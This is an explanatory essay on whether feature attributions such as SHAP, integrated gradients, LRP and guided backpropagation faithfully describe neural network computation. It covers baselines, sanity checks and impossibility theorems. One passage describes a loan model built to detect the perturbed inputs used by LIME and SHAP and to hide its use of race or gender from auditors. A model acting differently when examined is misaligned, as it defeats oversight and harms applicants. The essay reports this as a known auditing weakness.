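# Do feature attributions reflect what a neural network computes?

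## What does a feature attribution claim, and when is it faithful?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine learning model by scoring each part of the input. These parts, or features, can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. A high score marks a feature as important for that output. Most methods in common use date from the 2010s. Developers use them to find faults in models, auditors to check for bias, and scientists to look for patterns in their data. Researchers still disagree about what evidence would show how well the scores describe what happens inside the model.

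A neural network is a mathematical function that combines an input, written as a list of numbers, with a usually much longer list of numbers, the weights, which are fixed by training. Each unit in the first layer computes one number, its activation, from the input. Each unit in the second layer computes its activation from those of the first, and so on up to the output, which might be a score for the label "cat". Anyone who has the weights can see every step of this calculation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) find it strange for a science that researchers can measure every quantity in the network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand how the network arrives at its answers.

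A feature attribution summarizes a network's calculation for one input and one output as one number per feature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache get scores in favour of the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue gets a score against it. A doctor can read these three scores at a glance, but they leave out nearly all of the calculation, so whether they are faithful depends on which part they are meant to keep.

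### The main families of methods

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this to image networks, where the highest-scoring pixels are the ones that need the least change to move the class score the most. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for models that process text, points out that a gradient shows how to make a picture more of a cat, which is different from showing what makes it a cat.

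Removal methods are cruder. The user covers a patch of the image or deletes a word, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. This sum is a "surrogate", a small model that approximates the original model near one input, and its coefficients are the scores.

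*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and measures how far each one shifts the prediction. The order usually matters, so SHAP averages over all orders (in practice, over a sample or an approximation). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which moves gradually from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way.

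The remaining families use the network's internal parts. Backward relevance rules, such as layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, start with the output score and pass it back layer by layer. At each layer, they divide each unit's share among the units that fed it, until the whole score is assigned to the input. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is for image networks whose layers preserve position. It takes the grids of activations in the last such layer, weights each grid by its gradient for the chosen class, adds them up and displays the positive part as a heat map. The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for some of the networks in the paper.

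A transformer, the design behind current language models, computes attention weights that set how much the content at one word's position feeds into another's. Many people have read these weights directly as importance scores, and the survey by Lyu and colleagues reviews the long dispute over this practice. One objection is that after the first few layers each position already holds information mixed in from other words, so a large weight on the position of "great" need not be a large weight on the word "great".

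### Every score is a comparison

These methods often give different scores for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices built into each method that users rarely see. They conclude that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions.

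The easiest choice to understand is the baseline, the reference input against which a method measures a feature's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by the way people assign blame. When people call something the cause of an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened in its absence, and for a network somebody has to define "absence". The usual baseline is a black picture for images and a row of zeros in place of the words for text. Other options include the average of the data, a random training example or a blurred copy of the same image. SHAP in its original form starts from the average prediction. In many methods, the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property known as completeness.

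Suppose a bank's model turns down an applicant with a middling income. The applicant's income gets a positive score, counting in their favour, when they are compared with someone who has no income, but a negative score when they are compared with the typical successful applicant, even though the model and the applicant are the same in both cases.

Sarpong and Commey work through an even simpler case, a model that only multiplies two numbers. For the inputs 1 and 1, the output is 1. With a baseline of 0 and 0, integrated gradients gives each number half the credit. With a baseline of 1 and 0, the first number already has its final value, so the second gets all the credit. Both attributions are correct, but they explain changes from different baselines.

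With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's distance from black, so the black pixels of a black beetle score exactly zero, even if the network's output depends heavily on the beetle being black. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline for which the output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they are still relative to the baseline. Even a plain gradient, which needs no baseline, compares the network's output on an input with its output on a very slightly changed version of that input.

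### Faithful, or only convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most later work starts from this distinction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody, because nobody could read it. Asking people which words they would rely on, and presenting their answers as the explanation of the model, would give a plausible explanation that has no connection with the model.

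Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is highly plausible but not very faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model actually reached that prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful, so its usefulness is not a test of faithfulness. Their example is a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight is random. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness either, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would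 not need the explanation.

A strange-looking explanation is also ambiguous. If an attribution method gives high scores to "the" and "a" in a film review but not to "awesome", the method may have failed, or the model may really depend on "the" and "a" because of an accident in its training data.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that people can read is an approximation that loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for graded measures that would let a user judge whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

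### Behaviour and mechanism

As they pointed out, their definition does not specify what a network's reasoning process is or how to compare it with an explanation. Four years later, Lyu and colleagues still found no consistent formal definition. In August 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* described most work as relying either on the informal definition or on particular tests. In practice, researchers have used "faithful" to mean two different things.

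Attribution scores are behaviourally faithful if they predict well how the output changes when the input changes. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME on such a notion, requiring an explanation to match how the model behaves near the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models' explanations of their own answers, states the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

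Mechanistic faithfulness concerns the intermediate steps of a network's calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who call it explanatory faithfulness, require that the activations an explanation implies at each layer closely match the real ones. An explanation that reaches the same outputs by a different procedure does not meet their standard.

An attribution can correctly predict a system's behaviour without describing the steps that produce it. For example, a customer buys four apples at 3 dollars each and a melon at 5, and pays 17. Measured from an empty basket, the attribution is 12 for the apples and 5 for the melon. One cashier multiplied four by three and added five. Another read the 17 off a printed card that lists the total for every possible basket. The scores perfectly predict what both cashiers will charge, since either would ask for 12 without the melon. But they describe only the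 first cashier's steps. The second never worked out what the apples cost, so no step in that cashier's procedure corresponds to the 12.

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, without endorsing them. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, behaviour would determine mechanism, and there would be no need to distinguish them. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption because many different sorting programs return the same list, and it would be odd to insist on one explanation for all of them. The second assumption, that similar decisions on similar inputs involve similar reasoning, is also doubtful. Two photos of a cat might differ only in the length of the fur, and a network could still label one "cat" mainly because of the body shape and the other because of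 the ears. The third assumption, which heat maps need, is that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. This is false for the model that multiplies two numbers, because when both start at zero, changing only one has no effect on the output.

So behaviour is only partial evidence of what a network computes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) discusses circuits, small sub-networks that researchers cut out of a language model to explain one of its abilities. If a circuit and the full model agree on a single input, that gives very little information about whether they run similar algorithms. Agreement over many inputs is better evidence, but as the cashiers show, even agreement on every input doesn't prove that the algorithms are similar. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that models' explanations of themselves have the same problem. They can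 pass every behavioural test even though the process that produced them never referred back to the actual cause of the answer.

Some inventors of attribution methods claimed only to explain behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that their aim was to understand a network's input-output behaviour, and they saw it as an advantage that credit for an output can be divided without reference to how the network is built. On that reading, the second cashier is not a counterexample, because nobody claimed anything about the steps. This also seems the most defensible reading, because a list of input scores has no entries for intermediate stages and so cannot meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard by itself. At most, someone who has found the steps by other means can check whether the scores fit them. Phrases such as "the model's reasoning" make it very easy for readers to mistake a behavioural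 score for a mechanistic one.

### Debugging, auditing and investigating

To debug a model, a developer often needs to know only how it behaves. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A developer could tell from this, without examining the classifier's internals, that it would fail on other texts.

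Selvaraju and colleagues had a similar success with a network that distinguished doctors from nurses. Its accuracy on test images was only 82%, and Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The maps showed the team where to look, but they identified the cause by counting the training images, which came from a search engine. In those images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

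No one would infer from those maps that hair makes a person a nurse, but people do make that kind of inference about less familiar subjects. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it fails even when the model is perfectly accurate and the explanation is perfectly faithful. The explanation describes the model, and a model can predict a disease or an earthquake without working the way the disease or earthquake does. A claim about the world therefore needs evidence from outside the model.

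Auditing is harder, because the model's owner may want to pass. Lyu and colleagues describe a 2020 demonstration by Slack and colleagues that used models for decisions such as loans. The model contained a detector that could tell real applications from the artificially altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed in. It used sensitive features such as race or gender to decide on real applications, and harmless features to decide on the altered copies. The auditor's scores did not reveal the use of sensitive features, because they described the model's behaviour on inputs that no applicant would submit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also points out that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so an auditor cannot simply pick the more faithful one.

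Someone investigating an error usually wants to know the mechanism that caused it. Suppose one square of the second cashier's printed card has a misprint, so a customer with seven apples and two melons pays 41 dollars instead of 31. A SHAP calculation from an empty basket gives 26 dollars to the apples and 15 to the melons. These scores add up to 41 and correctly describe what this cashier charges. But they split the extra 10 dollars evenly between the apples and the melons, so they don't show that the error came from one square of the card.

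## Do the scores depend on how the network computes its answer?

The SHAP scores for the misprinted price card depend only on what the cashier charges for various baskets. Integrated gradients has the same limitation, and both methods have it by design. Other methods pass scores back through the network's internal layers, but experiments since 2018 have found that several of them depend on less of the network than their users had assumed.

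### The formulas

Let F be the function that a network computes, x the input with features x₁ to xₙ, and x′ the baseline. Both formulas come from economics, where they divide the cost of a joint project among its participants.

The Shapley value φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i switches from its baseline value to its real one, over all n! orders in which the features can switch one by one:

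φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [F(feature i and all those before it switched) − F(only those before it switched)]

The sum is over the orders in which the features can switch. SHAP in its original form differs slightly, because it averages over possible values of the features that have not yet switched instead of holding them at one fixed baseline. The exact calculation is infeasible for large inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even a single order would take 10,000 runs of the network.

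Integrated gradients moves all the features together, in a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1):

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The derivative is the output's sensitivity to feature i at one point on the line. The integral averages this sensitivity over the whole line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the feature's total change along the line. Software approximates the integral by adding up the gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value.

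Both methods satisfy completeness. If a₁ to aₙ are the scores, then

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness holds for Shapley values because the steps in every order lead from F(x′) to F(x), so the changes add up to the difference. For integrated gradients, it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it fixes only the total, not how a method divides it.

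Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, even if they are built differently. A method is implementation invariant if it always gives functionally equivalent networks the same scores. Shapley values and integrated gradients are implementation invariant because their formulas contain F and its derivatives but no weights or activations.

### Two networks that compute the same function

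A small example using the ReLU shows what this leaves out. The ReLU, the most common building block of the image networks in this field, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Network A computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). It starts with the second number and adds the amount, if any, by which the first exceeds it. Network B computes x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is the same procedure with the two numbers swapped. Both always output the larger of the two numbers.

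For the input (3, 1), network A computes 1 + 2 = 3. Here x₂ adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 1 through the ReLU unit, so its effects cancel. Network B computes 3 + 0 = 3. Its ReLU unit is off, so the output is just x₁.

The baseline is (0, 0). If x₁ switches first, the output rises from 0 to 3, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ switches first, the output rises to 1, and x₁ then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 2.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Integrated gradients uses the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). x₁ is the larger number along that line, so the output depends only on x₁ there, and the scores are 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

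These scores are the same for both networks, so they don't show whether two effects of x₂ cancelled or a unit was off. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repair or alter the network. If the ReLU unit broke and always produced 0, network A would output 1 for this input, while network B would still output 3.

The two methods also give different scores from each other, because they use different inputs and not because of the network's mechanism. One of the two Shapley orders passes through the point (0, 1), where x₂ is the larger number, and the straight line never does. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same difference for a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

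They defend implementation invariance partly on the grounds that people can divide credit without reference to how a network is built. They also point out that a large network often has more weights than it needs, so two training runs can end with different weights and the same function. If a bank retrained its loan model and got exactly the same decision for every possible applicant, someone it had turned down would be surprised to receive a different explanation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that without the axiom, the scores may carry information about the network's architecture.

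The axiom also helps prove that only one method meets a given set of conditions. Many paths lead from the baseline to the input, and each gives its own attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Eric Friedman, from the cost-sharing literature, that only these path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two further conditions. The further conditions are that features the function doesn't depend on get zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores. Sundararajan and colleagues then proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundberg and Lee proved a uniqueness result for Shapley values from a different set of conditions. The two results are compatible because Shapley values average over many paths.

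This is a good defence for questions about behaviour, but implementation invariance prevents the input scores from answering questions about mechanism. One way around this is to score the internal units as well as the inputs, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends integrated gradients to do so. In the example, the ReLU unit would get 2 of the 3 points in network A and none in network B. But a heat map over the input doesn't include the scores for internal units.

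### Methods that pass scores back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the network's intermediate values, because it divides each unit's share of the output among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. One popular variant, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions and produces much less noisy heat maps.

In network A, x₂ directly contributes 1 to the output of 3, and the ReLU unit contributes the other 2. That unit receives +3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The positive-only rule ignores the −1 and passes the unit's whole share to x₁, so the scores are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. In network B, the ReLU unit contributes nothing, and x₁ gets the full score of 3.

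| Method | Network A: x₁, x₂ | Network B: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| LRP, all contributions | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |

So a method can depend on a network's internal steps without describing them correctly. The positive-only rule distinguishes the two networks, but in network A it counts the route by which x₂ raises the output and omits the route that cancels it. Its score for x₂ is also a poor guide to behaviour, since the output stays at 3 if x₂ drops from 1 to 0.

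The version of LRP that keeps negative contributions gives both networks the same scores because, in ReLU networks without added constants, it gives the same result as multiplying each feature by its gradient, and gradients depend only on the function. This equivalence can fail when a network has added constants. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of equivalent networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which differ only in whether 1 is subtracted after or before a ReLU. For the input (3, 1), both output 1. DeepLIFT, a backward method that uses a baseline, gives x₁ and x₂ the scores 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. It replaces gradients with ratios of larger changes, which do not combine across layers the way gradients do.

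Guided backpropagation is a modified way of computing the gradient. To compute an ordinary gradient, software sends a signal from the output back to the input, and each ReLU unit that was off for this input blocks it. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal that arrives at a ReLU unit. This produces crisp pictures but discards evidence against the output. In the first network of the pair above, with x₁ at 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2. Guided backpropagation still gives x₂ a score of zero for every input.

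Grad-CAM works at one late layer, so its maps depend on how the designer divided the function into layers. A slight change of architecture can therefore alter the maps arbitrarily. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the map from guided backpropagation to get finer detail.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for an attribution heat map). They took Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output down to the input. After each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and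 pictures of clothing. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about digits and does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they don't reflect the relation between images and labels.

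Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. For example, one network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a copy with completely random weights. Both kinds of map resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that marks sharp transitions without using a network. An edge detector outlines the bird in a photo, and a viewer who expects an explanation can easily mistake the outline for one.

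Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many stages of randomisation, and the sizes of the scores stayed correlated with the original ones. But the signs became random, and with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that the multiplication has this effect, and found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

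Some of these results depend on the similarity measure. On one of the paper's four measures, a standard index of how alike two images look, the Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, also found a bug in the original code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the maps still didn't respond to changes in the last layer.

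### Why the later layers drop out

Sixt and colleagues ran the weight test on a wider range of backward methods. LRP with its popular settings, guided backpropagation and five other methods failed. Of the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed. They then proved why the positive-only rule fails.

Each backward step of that rule multiplies the list of relevance scores by a matrix (a table of numbers) with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other one. If all the relevance for "cat" starts in the left unit and all the relevance for "dog" starts in the right, then one layer down "cat" has 67% in the left unit and 33% in the right, and "dog" has the reverse. After five layers, the split is 50.2% and 49.8% for "cat" and the reverse for "dog", so the two explanations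 are nearly identical.

The general theorem covers infinite products of such matrices when the matrices converge to a limit, apart from some special cases. The columns of the first matrix are arrows that span a cone. Each further multiplication can only mix these arrows with positive weights, so the results stay inside the cone, which shrinks at every step until a single direction remains. From then on, the later layers of the network, which decide between the classes, can affect only the overall size of the scores, and software removes that difference when it rescales the map for display.

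Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the theorem alone doesn't show how strong the effect is in practice. Sixt and colleagues measured this by passing pairs of random relevance scores from a late layer back to the input. In two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified rules made the pairs almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The positive-only rule did this even in a six-layer network. For one photograph, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same.

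DeepLIFT avoids this fault because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing from DeepLIFT, it developed the same fault, as their theory predicted. This is good evidence that they had found the cause, though not for every method. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, and for PatternAttribution they had measurements but no proof. They also examined a common remedy, which keeps negative contributions in the last few layers and uses a rule that favors positive contributions in the layers below. In VGG-16, the later layers could then make whole regions of the map brighter or darker, but not change which details stood out within a region.

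*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) argues that guided backpropagation, LRP and two related methods tend to reproduce the input picture for the same reason. The weights of each hidden unit can be pictured as an arrow in the space of possible inputs. In an untrained network, these arrows point in all directions. The ReLU switches off the units whose arrows point away from the current input, leaving those on the input's side. An ordinary gradient adds the remaining arrows with a mixture of plus and minus signs, so they largely cancel. The modified rules remove the negative terms, and because the many remaining arrows are scattered evenly around the input, their sum points almost exactly at it.

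Zheng and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer and many random units. A further theorem, which assumes that the weight vectors of different units are at right angles and equally long, explains why the effect builds up over several layers. Random weights in VGG-16 nearly meet that condition. Trained weights meet it less well, and the trained network's maps reproduce the input less completely. Leaves and branches in the background disappear, while the edges of the bird remain. The maps therefore contain some information about what the network has learned, but on this account they show which parts of the picture get through the network's filtering rather than how much each part contributed to the output.

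The two explanations predict different results from changes other than randomisation. If the backward chain has already shrunk to one direction, no change in the top layers should alter the map. If the cause is alignment with the input, a change that disturbs the alignment should alter it. Zheng and colleagues therefore deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, keeping for example only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, which supports the alignment account. But deleting so many weights fills the matrices with zeros, and Sixt and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to some matrices of that kind, so the experiment doesn't refute their explanation. Under either account, a map can look sensible when the top of the network is random.

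### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. For a picture of a handwritten digit, a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a correct map for a random network may do the same, because the picture contains nothing else to respond to. If the two maps look alike, the picture may be the reason, and the attribution method may be sound. Most photographs in the standard collections have the same problem because they show one object in the centre.

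Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to respond to something that a random network would not single out. In one, every image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network and only the espresso for the trained one. As far as the task's design could show, the method's maps were also correct. The evidence consists of example maps that readers must judge by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Still, it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. It doesn't contradict the finding about later layers, because the networks they compared differed in all their layers, including the early ones.

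Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two kinds of test that rank attribution methods differently. They took 1,000 photographs, replaced the highest-scoring patches one after another with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's score for the class fell. On this test of behavioural faithfulness, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. On the randomisation test, the gradient methods beat guided backpropagation.

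They traced part of the contradiction to noise. A method does well on the test if its maps before and after randomisation have low similarity, and two maps of random noise have almost none. A method that ignored the network and output noise would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

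The other part comes from randomising the network from the top. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot make the output respond to it, whether or not their weights are random. A correct map will leave the lake blank in both cases. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map ought to have stayed similar too. They also argued that the strongest activations in the lower layers will probably keep dominating the output after randomisation. Zheng and colleagues dispute that this explains the stable maps. They computed maps from only the weakest tenth of the active units, and for the higher layers these looked the same as maps from the strongest tenth.

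Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise. The gradient methods then did worse, and guided backpropagation hardly changed. The other version doesn't compare maps at all. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

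score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Entropy here measures how evenly the attribution scores spread over their range. On this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, the opposite of the 2018 result.

All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested gave at least somewhat different attributions when the network's weights were randomized, so they all pass a test of whether the weights make any difference. But they all scored poorly in absolute terms, and no method was consistently the best. In some settings, Grad-CAM and two other methods ranked slightly below a control that assigned attributions at random. The new tests are also limited, with reliability between 0.53 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the original.

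### What a pass or a failure shows

Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect a map at all, and never to rank methods that pass. That seems right. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduces a new variant of LRP, similarly treats the test as one diagnostic among several. But Sarpong and Commey still list failing the sanity checks as the typical fault of methods with modified backward rules, and give guided backpropagation as their example.

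If a map stays the same when the network is randomised, that counts against the method only if a correct map would have changed. Anyone reporting such a failure should therefore show that the randomised network behaves differently on the image, and that the image contains more than one thing to highlight. The objections to randomisation mostly don't apply to the cat and spaniel maps, because Sixt and colleagues used the same photograph and the same network, with its weights unaltered, and changed only the output to be explained. If the maps for two classes are nearly identical, they cannot show why the network preferred one class to the other.

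Passing the sanity checks is weak evidence, since random noise also passes. A small adjustment can also make a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) adds a step to existing methods that compares the gradients for all the labels and sets some features' scores to zero. With this step, both LRP and gradient times input pass. The adjustment may improve the maps, but passing alone doesn't show that they are correct.

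This test also cannot establish mechanistic faithfulness, because randomizing the weights changes both a network's function and its internal steps, and integrated gradients can respond to the change in function alone. A better test would change the steps and keep the function. Networks A and B make this possible, since they compute the same function with the same architecture but different weights. Replacing A's weights with B's changes how the network reaches every answer, but the scores from Shapley values and integrated gradients stay exactly the same.

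## What do the impossibility proofs show?

Many users of attribution scores only want to predict a network's behaviour and don't need to know how it works inside. For example, a rejected applicant asks whether a higher income would get the loan approved, and a hospital asks whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores can be no more informative than a coin toss, even for questions like these.

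### Same score, opposite behaviour

Suppose three loan models each give 50 points to an applicant who earns $30,000 a year. Between $25,000 and $35,000, the score rises with income in one model, falls in another and stays flat in the third. All three give 40 points at the baseline, which is an income of zero, and no other feature affects the score. By completeness, the attribution for income must then be 50 − 40 = 10 points in every model. The applicant learns that income counted for 10 points in their favour, but not whether earning more would help.

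The proof generalises this example. Take any input, any feature, and any behaviour g of the output as that feature varies within some range around its current value. Then for any number at all, there is a model that behaves like g within the range and gives the feature that number as its score. To build the model, Bilodeau and colleagues keep g inside the range and attach a straight line outside it. By completeness,

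score = g(current value) − average output over the baseline

Tilting the line changes the average and leaves g alone, so they tilt it until the score comes out as desired.

The construction assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP in its usual form and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The baseline must also include at least one value outside the range, as a black image normally does, and the class of possible models must include the bent lines, as ReLU networks of moderate size do.

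The theorem limits every rule for reading the scores. Suppose a user has to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let the specificity be the rate of correct answers that the rule guarantees when the output rises, and the sensitivity the rate that it guarantees when the output falls. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A perfect rule would reach 2. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "rises" gives 0 + 1 = 1. No rule can exceed 1, because some rising model and some falling model have identical scores, and the rule has to treat them alike.

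It follows that a positive score does not show that increasing the feature would help someone get a different decision (known as recourse), and that a score of zero does not show that the model ignores a spurious feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the scores.

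### From the worst case to trained networks

A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including models that training might never produce, so the scores may still work well on typical networks despite the theorem. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues first took a very simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x with a random number a, and showed that for some baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the function's slope at least a quarter of the time.

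They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied each tested feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and compared the change in output with its attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to random guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

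The recourse experiments are weaker evidence than they look, because the team took a high score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. Even in the model 2x, an input below the baseline gets a negative score, although increasing it would raise the output. A careful user would allow for this by checking which side of the baseline the input is on. The sign problem may also explain why integrated gradients did better when every feature's baseline was set to its minimum, since no input can then be below it. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every way of reading the scores.

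If the model is linear, all these methods still recover its behaviour exactly. If the user only asks about a sufficiently small change to the input, the plain gradient is reliable, but complete and linear methods are not, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, far from the input.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times. To find out whether a feature matters, the user tries n random values of it within a range of width δ. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in that range, and can never change faster than a known rate L, the chance of noticing is

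1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together, and ten pixels of a watermark would take an estimated 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. The known limit on the rate of change is essential because without it the output could have a narrow spike between the values tried.

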